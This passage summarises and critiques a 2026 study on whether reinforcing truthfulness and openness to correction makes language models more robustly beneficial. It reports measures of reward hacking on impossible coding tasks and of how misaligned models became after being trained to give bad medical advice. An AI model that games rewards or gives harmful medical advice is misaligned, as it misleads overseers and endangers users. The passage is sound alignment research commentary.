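Trainers can also reward good behaviour directly. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of an ordinary OpenAI training mix with realistic conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They compared the resulting model with one trained on the ordinary mix using the same amount of compute. The model trained with the added conversations did better on 44 of 53 independent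 evaluations and scored 9.1 percentage points higher on average. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

The benefits extended beyond the subjects in the conversations. When the added 5% covered only health, the model's score for avoiding reward hacking on impossible coding tasks rose from 14% to 40%. The benefits also depended on the reward. When the researchers kept the same varied conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, they found no significant improvement on any of ten representative evaluations.

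To test whether beneficial traits persist through later training, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained models to give bad medical advice. A model that had not yet been through reinforcement learning lost 36 points on a general test of misalignment, while one already trained on beneficial traits lost only 8. Their scores on a health test fell by similar amounts, 35 and 31 points respectively. Both models therefore learned to give bad advice, but the effect spread less beyond health in the model trained on beneficial traits.

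This is some of the best evidence that earlier reinforcement can protect a disposition during later training. But the protection may not depend on reinforcing beneficial traits, because the comparison model had no reinforcement learning at all. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a large amount of ordinary reinforcement learning might also make existing good behaviour harder to dislodge.

The experiment varied the content and the reward but not the timing. A direct test of persistence would place the same conversations at the beginning, at the end or throughout a training run, then apply the same harmful training to each model. Including a model trained only with ordinary reinforcement learning would show how much of the protection came from the conversations.
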